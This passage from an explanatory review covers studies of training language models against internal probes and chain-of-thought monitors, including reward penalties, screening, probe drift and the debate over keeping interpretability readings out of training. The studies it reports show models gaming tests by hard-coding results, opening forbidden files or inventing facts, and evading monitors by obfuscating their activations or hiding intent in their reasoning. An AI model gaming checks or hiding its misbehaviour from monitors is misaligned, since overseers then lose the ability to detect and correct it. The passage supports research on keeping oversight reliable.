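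Two more probes score the replies, one for retractions and one for corrections. A retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, which is easier than supplying the right fact, so the team adjusted the reward during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40. They also multiplied the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for whether the reply was readable and one for whether it was on topic, so that gibberish earns little even if the probe scores it highly. All the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.

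After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. It also needs the probes when in use. They flag doubtful claims, and the model writes 32 replies to each. A majority vote decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and the system inserts the reply with the highest probe score into the answer. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

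| Source of the reduction | Size | Needs probes at run time |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 points | No |
| Inserted replies make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 points | Yes |
| Replies retract or correct false claims | 13 points | Yes |

Without the probes, the trained model gives only the 10% reduction. Some of the remaining reduction does not depend on training. The reduction was 31% when the system kept its replies out of the answer, and the original Gemma did about as well with the probes and inserted replies but no reinforcement learning. Inserted replies also led the model to make about 7% fewer claims per answer, which may account for a little of the improvement.

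The trained model on its own made as many claims as before, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, apart from a drop of two points on a broad test of knowledge. Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and judged the final answers, so the evaluation could miss errors that the probes had learned from Gemini, although the team also checked samples by hand.

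Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 replies, running them on either the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. The success rates were almost the same, though this comparison used only one training run. The probes that look for false claims also remained useful. Of the claims they flagged, 85% to 88% were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in an earlier test, but in that test it did not rely on another probe to find the claims. We therefore can't tell from these results whether training made it worse.

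Gemma's activations were also more informative than its own ratings. With 256 replies to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma made by rating the replies from 1 to 10.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, but they acknowledge that longer training might change this. Their task favoured this result, because a model that doesn't know the right fact can still earn a reward honestly by retracting the claim.

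### Honest policies and two kinds of failure

Earlier studies of detector evasion had directly rewarded models for harmful output. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) instead built a programming environment in which reward hacking arises during ordinary training. The model writes a Python function and can see the test that will score it. Longer answers receive less reward, so the highest-reward answer hard-codes the expected result. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on a probe for deception.

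They classify the outcomes by the model's *policy*, meaning how it responds to its inputs. Some models kept an honest policy. Some learned an *obfuscated policy*, in which they hard-coded the result but wrote text that the probe did not flag, typically by adding a justification. Others had *obfuscated activations*, meaning that they wrote deceptive text but the accompanying activations no longer triggered the probe.

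Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the penalty encourages only obfuscated policies. They prove this for policy-gradient methods, which developers ordinarily use to train language models with reinforcement learning. Those methods leave out the second term above, so they don't directly push the model to write the same text with different activations. A frozen copy would not prevent an obfuscated policy, because the deceptive text gets a low score even from the original model.

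Increasing both the detector penalty and the KL penalty made honest policies more likely. A larger detector penalty lowers the reward for each detected hack. A larger KL penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model, which rarely hard-codes results or writes convoluted excuses for doing so. With both penalties high enough, honest models passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat, and this held for all four models in the study. The February abstract says that such settings "can yield" honest policies, while the abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* for the ICML conference says "reliably yield".

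Activations changed even without a detector penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning in this environment lowered the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Refitting the probes to the same general examples after training did not fix this. But a probe fitted to examples of hard-coding itself still had an AUROC of 1, so the models still encoded the behaviour. The share of their answers that endorsed hard-coding also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models may therefore have come to represent hard-coding as honest, which would leave a deception probe little to detect.

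Adding the detector penalty did not increase this drift, which is reassuring about the penalty. But the drift occurs even without it, so a company that never trains on its probe's readings still cannot assume that the probe will keep working through reinforcement learning.

### A forbidden file

In a Goodfire study, Fel and colleagues tested an internal penalty on a different kind of cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to play an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model reads some numbers from a file and combines them to reach a target. The prompt includes a range that contains the target and an instruction not to open a second file, which contains the exact target. The reward is 0.8 + 0.2/n for a solution on the nth attempt and zero for a failure.

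The team scored each run of the game by its highest activation along a direction for cheating. For every standard deviation a run scored above the average of the 32 runs on the same problem, they subtracted 0.4 from its reward, and they added 0.4 for every standard deviation below. A run that opened the forbidden file, solved the problem at the first attempt and scored 1.5 standard deviations above average would earn 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. An honest run that needed four attempts would earn 0.85 before the adjustment, and 1.05 after it if it scored half a standard deviation below average. The adjustment shrank when the runs on a problem earned similar rewards, and disappeared when they all earned the same.

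Fel and colleagues took the direction either from a probe fitted to the model's own permitted and forbidden file reads, or from a difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to software tasks. They computed the score in three ways. In the first, they used the current model's activations and treated the score as a plain number. In the second, they also let gradients pass through the score. In the third, they ran the text through a larger frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. They ran each version with three random seeds.

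With ordinary training, the share of runs that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. With any of the three internal penalties, the models almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end they solved 96% to 98% of the problems without it. Discarding every run that opened the file, which requires no probe, worked in only one of three seeds.

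A solution counted as honest if the model had not opened the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also get full marks by learning that pattern. Some developers would call that a shortcut too. The pattern gave the model an easy alternative to opening the forbidden file, which many real tasks do not offer.

To test the original probe after training, the team ran a fixed set of game records from the untrained model through each trained one. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, when gradients passed through the score, but only to 0.87–0.90 with the other internal penalties. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the models still encoded the forbidden action, but in a different direction.

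The result for the frozen scorer helps explain the smaller drop. That reward did not depend on the trained model's own activations, yet the original probe still lost some accuracy on them. Part of the drift must therefore have been a side effect of learning the task, as Taufeeque and colleagues also found. Because the test used old text, it does not show whether the probe would detect a new kind of cheating that the model learned during training.

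The effect carried over to chess, which none of the models had trained on in this experiment. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models 512 puzzles along with a forbidden file that contained the best move.

| | Opened the forbidden file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary Countdown training | 99% | 1% |
| Internal penalty, model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
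| Internal penalty, frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

The models had evidently learned more than to avoid one file name. But both tasks place the answer in a file that the prompt forbids, so the transfer is between similar tasks. The frozen scorer's advantage is also hard to interpret because it was a much larger model. It may have done better because it read the text more accurately, not because it was frozen.

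### Ten seeds in three environments

Simple penalties were much less successful in a larger study from November 2026. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments, with ten random seeds per experiment.

In the first, the model solves programming problems and can cheat by replacing the function that tests its code. In the second, it answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, and earns partial credit for agreeing with a wrong one. In the third, it writes short biographies and can earn more by inventing facts, because the reward puts too much weight on detail. The model discovered these hacks during training, without being instructed or previously fine-tuned to cheat.

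Wong and colleagues compared two fallible monitors, a probe that read the current model's activations and a much larger language model that judged the text. In the programming environment, the probe had been fitted to other kinds of deception. Before training began, it caught only 51% of the hacks and flagged nearly 10% of other answers. The basic intervention subtracted the value of a correct answer from the reward whenever the monitor flagged an answer.

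In the programming environment, every run ended in reward hacking without a monitor, and most still did with a simple penalty from either monitor. Models trained with the probe penalty finished slightly worse at honest programming than the untrained model. In the other two environments, the simple probe penalty did not reduce hacking.

To see whether low accuracy was to blame, the researchers built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. The rewards help to explain why random errors do less harm. Passing the tests earned 3, valid code earned 0.5, and an alarm cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns on average

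0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread, so it earned

0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore earns more reward on average, and the model cannot predict which hacks will escape detection. A real monitor, however, makes systematic errors. If it always misses one form of cheating, the model can learn to use that form and get a reward of 3.5 every time. This arithmetic also doesn't fully explain the results, because at 70% accuracy it gives an average reward of 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work, yet that monitor still did relatively well.

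In December 2025, Wong and colleagues had reported a much better result in an earlier version of the programming environment. None of three runs with a probe penalty learned to hack, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. By comparison, one run hacked under an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy. That experiment used fewer seeds and stopped after 200 steps instead of 400. More importantly, its probe had been trained on hacks from the same environment.

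The new study supports that explanation. The researchers again fitted a probe to the environment's own hacks, this time for a somewhat easier set of problems, and the probe suppressed hacking. The examples of hacks came from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat, so a developer would have to let the model discover the hack at least once before fitting such a probe.

Goodfire's probe was also trained on the task it was used on. But Goodfire's difference of means came from software tasks and worked as well, so the choice of examples cannot fully explain the success on Countdown. It probably helped that Countdown was easy to solve honestly. In Wong and colleagues' programming environment, the untrained model solved only about 20% of the problems, so cheating offered a much larger gain than on Countdown.

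### Why the studies disagree about drift

Wong and colleagues measured drift by running the same text through the trained and original models and subtracting the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. With simple probe penalties in the programming environment, the trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, and the drift came once cheating was common. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to encourage drift, contrary to what Taufeeque and colleagues found.

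Several results suggest that the penalty caused this drift. The drift was strongest at the layer the probe read and weaker at a nearby one. The earliest layer tested did not drift, and the scores at two later layers rose slightly. Drift also tended to increase with the size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward, although that correlation was weak (0.24).

The best evidence is a run in which the model never learned to hack, so the probe's drift cannot have been a side effect of its doing so. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of hacking after training, the share it caught had dropped from 89% to 48%. During training, the model's behaviour had not looked suspicious, and the probe's accuracy had improved. The researchers had set its threshold so low that it wrongly flagged about 60% of the answers at first, but by the end it flagged almost none.

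These findings are consistent with the proof, which shows that the gradient contains no term for lowering the score of a fixed text. A penalty can still change activations indirectly. Answers that happen to score low receive more reward, so the update makes them more likely. The same update may also lower the scores of similar answers, which then receive more reward too. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model would break this cycle, because changes in the trained model's activations would no longer affect the reward. Wong and colleagues used the current model's activations because they consider this the most realistic setup for large training runs.

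The remaining disagreement is about how much drift the detector penalty adds. Taufeeque and colleagues saw large changes without any penalty, perhaps because their models came to treat hard-coding as acceptable. Those changes may have made a smaller effect of the penalty hard to detect. The studies also used different models and tasks. Wong and colleagues varied the detector penalty but kept the KL penalty fixed, so they did not test the advice to raise both.

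A probe can therefore become unreliable even when the model behaves well. The probe fitted to the programming environment's own hacks caused no drift when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, its score for the same text fell by 0.32, although the probe still suppressed hacking.

### Designs that worked better

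A larger penalty suppressed hacking more, but it could also outweigh the reward for doing the task. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of the runs ended up producing useless answers, such as a program that returned its input unchanged. These answers failed the tests but avoided the penalty.

Wong and colleagues got better results with probes by *screening*, which means leaving flagged answers out of the update. An answer that escapes a penalty gains an advantage over the flagged answers in its group. Under screening, the algorithm no longer makes that comparison, so a low probe score earns no bonus. Screening prevented drift entirely in the programming environment, but models still learned hacks that the probe missed. (GRAFT, the method of Ward and colleagues, also avoids a penalty, but lets flagged answers train a removable part of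 the network.)

Even when screening used the true labels, hacking broke out in four of ten runs. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own test and failed the real one. Some answers replaced the function but also solved the problem, and others replaced it but failed even their own test. Screening left both kinds in the training data, so the model could still learn to replace the function. A lower threshold can remove more of these borderline answers, but it also discards more honest ones.

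Easier problems also reduced hacking, because the model could earn more reward by solving them. When the researchers replaced hard problems with easier ones, raising the share that the untrained model solved from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking. More capable language models also made better judges during training, even though they had scored about the same as less capable ones in a test beforehand.

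Wong and colleagues combined these changes in the medical and biography environments. They used a lower threshold and easier problems for both monitors. They also used screening with the probe and a more capable judge for the text. The table shows the change in hacking rate compared with training without a monitor.

| | Medical questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple penalty | No reduction | No reduction |
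| Probe, improved design | −22.4 points | −9 points |
| Language-model judge, simple penalty | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Language-model judge, improved design | −23.2 points | −86.2 points |

On the medical questions, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. Across the whole study, however, Wong and colleagues found no method that fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, and they advise developers not to treat monitoring as a substitute for a well-designed environment.

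The improved probe remained much worse than the judge on the biographies, and neither screening nor easier problems helped it. The researchers had fitted it to a general collection of invented facts. It caught 68% of the hacked biographies in a test before training, but only about 30% of those the model learned to write during training.

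## What happens to a concept when training pushes directly on its detector?

Developers can also put a detector's score directly into the loss and backpropagate through the detector into the model's activations. The model can then lower the score without changing what it writes.

### Satisfying a probe without changing behaviour

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried an early version of this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training. They fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments and added to the usual loss the probability of toxicity that a fixed probe computed from the activations. A developer might do this so that a model can learn from unfiltered web text without picking up its tone. Before training, the model gave toxic replies to 22 of 100 test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 38, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised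 it to 35, a difference small enough to be chance. The fixed probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, and a refitted probe scored 0.973.

Wehner and Fritz also used a probe to build preference data. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the reply the probe scored lowest was labeled as chosen and the one it scored highest as rejected. No gradient passed through the probe. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC was 0.977 afterwards. When a text classifier picked the pairs instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but a refitted probe had an AUROC of only 0.770. So training that doesn't use a probe can still make a concept harder for a probe to detect. Each result comes from one noisy run.

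Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, relied on probes much more heavily. They took two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers never trained it to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction. The model answers harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe at one layer gives each token of its answers a score z, which is positive when the token looks harmful. The loss is

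average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL penalty.

A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or below adds nothing. The KL penalty applies only to ordinary prompts, so the loss doesn't specify what a good answer to a harmful prompt would be.

With a fixed probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, whose average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved to the safe side of the probe's threshold. For example, if harmful tokens score 2, harmless tokens score −2, and the threshold is 0, lowering every score by 3 gives −1 and −5. The loss is then zero and the probe flags nothing, but its AUROC is still 1 because harmful tokens still score higher than harmless ones. Wehner and Fritz suspected a similar shift in their fine-tuned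 models and thought that a lower threshold would restore much of the probe's accuracy.

Libon and colleagues then updated the probe after each of the 50 training steps, using the current model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers. A general shift now helped only briefly, because the probe's threshold moved too. The table shows harmfulness on requests kept out of training.

| | Mistral | Llama without its refusal direction |
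|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen updated probes on nonlinear features | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the last row, any of the 16 probes could flag a token. Refitting the probes from scratch after every step worked about as well as updating them.

The method also raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe. The test compares what the model says when asked plainly with what it says under pressure. When a user demanded an article proving that the T. rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and secret memos, while a trained model objected that the T. rex was real.

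Newly trained linear probes could still detect both concepts. For harmfulness, their AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. On the pressure test itself, it was only about 0.7, but it had been no better before training. These are the best scores from any layer, and the probes were tested on stored texts, mostly from other sources, so the scores don't show how well a probe would detect new misbehaviour by the trained model. They also don't show whether a probe that a developer was already using would still work.

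### Recipes instead of refusals

The loss only marks what is unwanted, so the models learned strange ways to avoid it. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, such as a program for secretly mining cryptocurrency that consisted of little more than settings. When asked how to post fake reviews, one model introduced a strategy and then listed the numbers from 1 to 61. A large share of the answers were broken text, particularly on Mistral, and at most 1% were explicit refusals. The models refused no more than 6% of safe requests. The honesty training did not produce broken text.

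The improvement was also easy to undo by accident. Libon and colleagues took the Llama model trained with 16 probes and fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B ended at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A company that customises its models after safety training would have to repeat the probe training or do it last.

### Backpropagating through the probe or using it as a reward

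At Goodfire, Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment and compared it with a reward that sends no gradient through the activations. To compute this reward, a frozen copy of the starting model processed each answer, and a difference of means scored how harmful each token looked. The reward then penalised each token for the harm in the text from that point on, with more distant tokens counting less. The table shows the results for Mistral.

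| | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Safe requests answered, fresh set | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Preference training with a text judge | 0.25 | 92% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Updated probe in the loss | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

The reward from the frozen copy reduced harmfulness most and barely affected the original probe, but the model refused a fifth of the safe requests, and a third of the safe requests in the fresh set. For each method, the researchers had picked the least harmful version that kept 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of safe requests. The frozen-copy version answered exactly 80%, so some of its advantage may come from refusing more requests.

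Refusals don't explain the whole difference, however. Putting the probe in the loss could also bring harmfulness down to between 0.05 and 0.07 on the two models, but they then answered only 36% to 52% of safe requests. With the frozen-copy reward, Llama reached a harmfulness of 0.01 and answered 86% of safe requests, compared with 0.19 and 90% with the probe loss. The original probe's AUROC was 0.85 with the reward and 0.52 with the probe loss. These results all come from a single seed.

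The two methods differ in several ways, so Fel and colleagues ran further tests to find out what had damaged the original probe. When they used a probe as a reward, without gradients through its score, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. A difference of means computed on the current model's activations did no more damage than one computed on the frozen copy's. But when they added a loss with gradients through the original probe to a method that had left that probe at 0.82, its AUROC fell to 0.67. The gradient through the probe therefore seems to have caused most of the damage.

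These runs lasted only 50 updates. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and found that a reward on the current model's activations can cause drift without any such gradient. A frozen copy may therefore matter more in longer runs.

How far the concept direction moved was a poor guide to whether the monitor still worked. Under the frozen-copy reward, the difference of means on Mistral rotated by about 50°, but the original probe still worked. Suppose harmfulness used to move an activation 5 units along (1, 0) and now moves it 5 units along (0.64, 0.77), which is 50° away. A probe that uses only the first coordinate still detects a shift of 3.2 units, which may be enough if that coordinate varies little for other reasons. Testing the probe on labelled examples is therefore a better check than measuring the angle.

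Longer training widened the gap between the original and refitted probes. After 400 updates with the probe in the loss, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. The activations also grew so large that many tokens exceeded a size limit and were ignored in training, so the measured loss could be low merely because it left them out.

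With the frozen-copy reward, the original probe still scored 0.85 after 400 updates, and harmfulness was 0.01. But the model was no longer much use as an assistant, because it answered harmful requests with long moralising monologues and answered only 40% of safe ones.

### Which penalties last

Harmfulness is easier to suppress with a penalty than reward hacking is, because nothing else in the training rewards harmful answers. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu of Carnegie Mellon University, tested both kinds of penalty in November 2026 on a task where cheating earns reward. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to write programs in an environment with known loopholes, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any correct answer.

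Their main monitor is a small network that reads the activations up to each token and gives a score for hacking. They fitted it before training, on examples of honest work and cheating written by another language model, and then kept it fixed. (They did set one threshold after looking at answers from a model that had learned to cheat, so they had not prepared everything in advance.)

In the reward version, each flagged token lost 4 points, and an answer with many flagged tokens lost its 4-point bonus for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for all 720 steps in all three seeds. An ordinary linear probe did about as well. A difference of means did worse because it also flagged ordinary text, and the researchers stopped that run at step 90 after the reward collapsed. The successes fit Wong and colleagues' findings on probes fitted to an environment's own hacks, since the examples here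 showed the same loopholes that the model could use.

In the direct version, the researchers put the monitor's score into the loss and let gradients pass through it. They tried four monitors with three seeds each. Hacking eventually rose in ten of the twelve runs, although in some it stayed low for the first 300 steps. The other two runs used a variant of the small network.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran 553 stored answers, about half of which contained hacks, through the trained models. The monitors still flagged nearly all the hacks after training with the reward. After training with the direct penalty, they flagged none of the answers at their original thresholds, even in the two runs where the model had behaved well, so a developer could not have told those runs from the failed ones by counting alarms.

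The monitors may still have held the information. One that never raised an alarm still distinguished hacking tokens from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993. Its scores had fallen below the threshold but still ranked the tokens in almost the same order, as in the example with harmful scores of −1 and harmless ones of −5. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest resetting the thresholds or updating the monitors during training, but tested neither.

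### Five levels of monitoring

"The concept is still monitorable" can mean that the old probe still works or that researchers could build a new detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels by how much of the original monitor has to change.

| Level | Monitor | What its success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | The old direction still separates the two groups |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still readable along some direction |
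| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still holds the information, perhaps in a form no linear probe can read |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The model still encodes the concept somewhere |
| 5 | Another model that reads the text | The concept shows in the input or output |

Success at level 5 does not show whether anyone can read the concept inside the trained model. It can still show that the model is misbehaving, which matters more to most users than where the information is.

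Before level 1, someone who runs a monitor also needs to check whether the original probe still works at its original threshold. AUROC does not measure this, as the silent monitors for GPT-OSS-20B show. Resetting a threshold takes far fewer labelled examples than fitting a new probe, so it is worth trying first.

Every level except the last needs labelled texts that a developer can run through the new model. To cover new kinds of misbehaviour, the texts should include some of the trained model's own outputs, among them some that the monitor did not flag.

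### How a concept moves

In experiments and toy models, Fel and colleagues found that training can make the original probe fail by moving the concept to another direction, making it readable only by a nonlinear probe, or erasing it from the layer. They analyse the first two outcomes by removing a concept's direction outright and continuing training.

Take a network with two activations, z₁ and z₂, that predicts x + u by adding them. Here x is a useful feature, u is an unwanted one, and both are independent with an average square of 1. At first z₁ = x and z₂ = u. The developers then delete z₂. The output is now just x, and the network has an error of −u on every example. Its weights can fix this by adding some of u to z₁. If z₁ = x + a·u, the error is (a − 1)·u, and gradient descent on half the squared error changes a by

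a ← a + η(1 − a),

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and it passes 0.65 after ten steps. Meanwhile, the old encoding in z₂ receives no gradient and doesn't change.

The concept returns quickly because the network's last layer already uses z₁, and the error pushes the earlier weights to supply exactly what is missing. A refitted linear probe can detect the concept in its new place. But u now shares a direction with x, so if the developers delete that direction too, they also delete the useful feature.

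The bird classifier behaved in much the same way when the researchers penalised a fixed background direction. It relied less on that direction but began to represent the background along another, and its accuracy improved when they recomputed the direction more often. How fast a concept moves depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would help with the task, so a recomputation schedule that works for one training run may be too slow for another.

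### How it changes form or vanishes

At layer 9 of the bird model, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average activation the same for water and land backgrounds. The original probe's AUROC was then 0.44 and a refitted linear probe's was 0.59, both close to guessing. But the layer still contained information about the background that these linear probes missed. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

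A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose images with water produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and images with land produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, because the product is 1 for water and −1 for land. The next layer can compute something equivalent with neurons that output max(0, z), because

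|z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|

is 2 for water and −2 for land, and each absolute value is the sum of two such neurons. The concept is then linear again and later layers can use it as before. A probe at a later layer (level 4) can therefore reveal it even if nobody has fitted a nonlinear probe.

The nonlinear encoding appeared with methods that erase the information a linear probe can detect, but the penalties on reliance did not produce it at the same layer.

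A concept can also disappear, as the background probably did at the last layer of the bird model under the Gradient × Input penalty. Only the classifier came after that layer, and it was less powerful than the nonlinear probe that failed there, so it is unlikely to have found information that the probe missed. In the middle of a network, a nonlinear probe's failure is weaker evidence that a concept is gone, because the information might be spread over several tokens or depend on many activations at once. Fel and colleagues also don't claim that their three cases are the only ones.

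### Does constant refitting help or harm?

Refitting seems necessary for developers who put a probe in the loss, since fixed probes failed on both harmfulness and reward hacking. But in February 2026 Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study by Wong and colleagues, worried about refitting. He argued that if a model is trained against one fixed probe, researchers can probably fit another one afterwards. If they keep refitting the probe and training against it, they push the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. He also expected refitting to make the training more effective, which would tempt developers to do it.

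A toy model from Fel and colleagues shows that this can happen. They trained a small network on a task where the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with an unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. For 6,000 steps, they removed the feature's direction, then recomputed it and removed it again at regular intervals. The table shows how much of the feature's variation each probe could predict and the network's accuracy after one more removal.

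| | Recomputed every 20 steps or more | Recomputed every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 90% to 93% | At most 1.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | – | 99% |
| Accuracy after a fresh removal | About 50% | 80% |

When the intervals between removals were long, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding, which a probe could read and another removal could delete, but when they were short, it kept using the feature through an encoding that linear probes could not read. A linear encoding grows back faster because the later layers can already read it, whereas they have to learn to decode a nonlinear one. But each removal deletes only the linear encoding, so if removals come often enough, the nonlinear one keeps growing until the network relies on it instead.

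When the researchers removed the nonlinear layer above, the network still held the hidden encoding but could no longer use it, and its accuracy fell to 50%. These results come from one run of a tiny network.

Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after every step and saw almost none of this. Fresh linear probes lost at most 0.04 of AUROC on held-out texts like those they were fitted to. The clearest warning came from the runs that refitted the probes from scratch each time, in which some later layers became harder to read. Goodfire's longer run of the same method agrees with their main result. After 400 updates, a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the gain was similar in a model trained without any harmfulness penalty.

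The number of updates alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although 400 is still far fewer than 6,000. The constraint on the toy model was also stricter, because each removal deleted every linear trace of the feature, whereas the probe loss only requires scores below −1. A model can meet that requirement with harmful and harmless text still far apart, as long as both score below −1.

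Another, probably more important, difference is that the toy network needed the feature to do its task and had no acceptable substitute, so training kept restoring it. The harmfulness training never rewarded harmful answers, and the model could lower its loss by writing something else, even a fajita recipe. This fits Nanda's view that an intervention can be fairly weak if the model has an easy alternative, but must be very robust if the model can do well only by breaking it.

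If this explanation is right, constant refitting is most dangerous in reinforcement learning that rewards the behaviour the probe is meant to prevent, which is also where developers would most like to use it. Researchers could test this by repeating the direct penalties on GPT-OSS-20B for thousands of steps, refitting the monitors during training and regularly checking the model with nonlinear probes and probes at other layers. In the meantime, developers who need to keep an existing monitor can more safely use a reward that doesn't pass gradients through the probe. This method needed no refitting in Goodfire's harmfulness runs.

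## Does training on internal readings spoil them as an independent test?

Some critics would keep internal readings out of training altogether, even where a particular monitor survives. They want the readings to serve as a *held-out test*, a check that training has never optimised. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When training optimises a measure, the measure may stop tracking what developers want to know.
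2. Internal readings may be the last check on a model that behaves well whenever someone is watching.
3. Developers should therefore keep internal readings out of training.

Both premises are stated only as possibilities, so the conclusion needs further support. The critics also have to assume that damage to one reading spreads to others, that readings stay accurate if developers leave them out of training, and that anyone who wants to train on readings must first show that doing so is safe. Experiments can test the premises and the first two assumptions, but not the third, which concerns the burden of proof.

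### The Most Forbidden Technique

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the argument its popular name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). Mowshowitz says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on what an interpretability technique finds there, because they rely on that technique to learn when the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had made a similar point in 2022, writing that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect.

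Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI study of written reasoning, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). In the study, one language model read another's *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, during programming tasks. This could reveal far more reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the reader was the weaker model.

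The researchers then made the reader's verdict part of the reward. At first the model became more capable without hacking more, so a developer who stopped there would have judged the method a success. With further training, the model still hacked fairly often, but its reasoning looked harmless and the reader no longer detected the hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* concludes that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and hides the intent. An ordinary reward was enough to cause this, since no gradients passed from the reader into the model.

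The result may not carry over to activations. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss plans that a model carries out but no longer writes down, whereas a new probe or a probe at another layer may still find a concept that has moved to another direction in the activations. But developers who can no longer trust the written reasoning can turn to the activations, and if the activations become unreadable, they have no further fallback. A commenter on a later post by Neel Nanda called this the core of the critics' case.

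A chain of thought can still be an incomplete record even if it is left out of training. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could avoid mentioning its deception there. This is the main reason to think that developers may one day have to rely on internal readings alone.

### Does leaving a reading out of training protect it?

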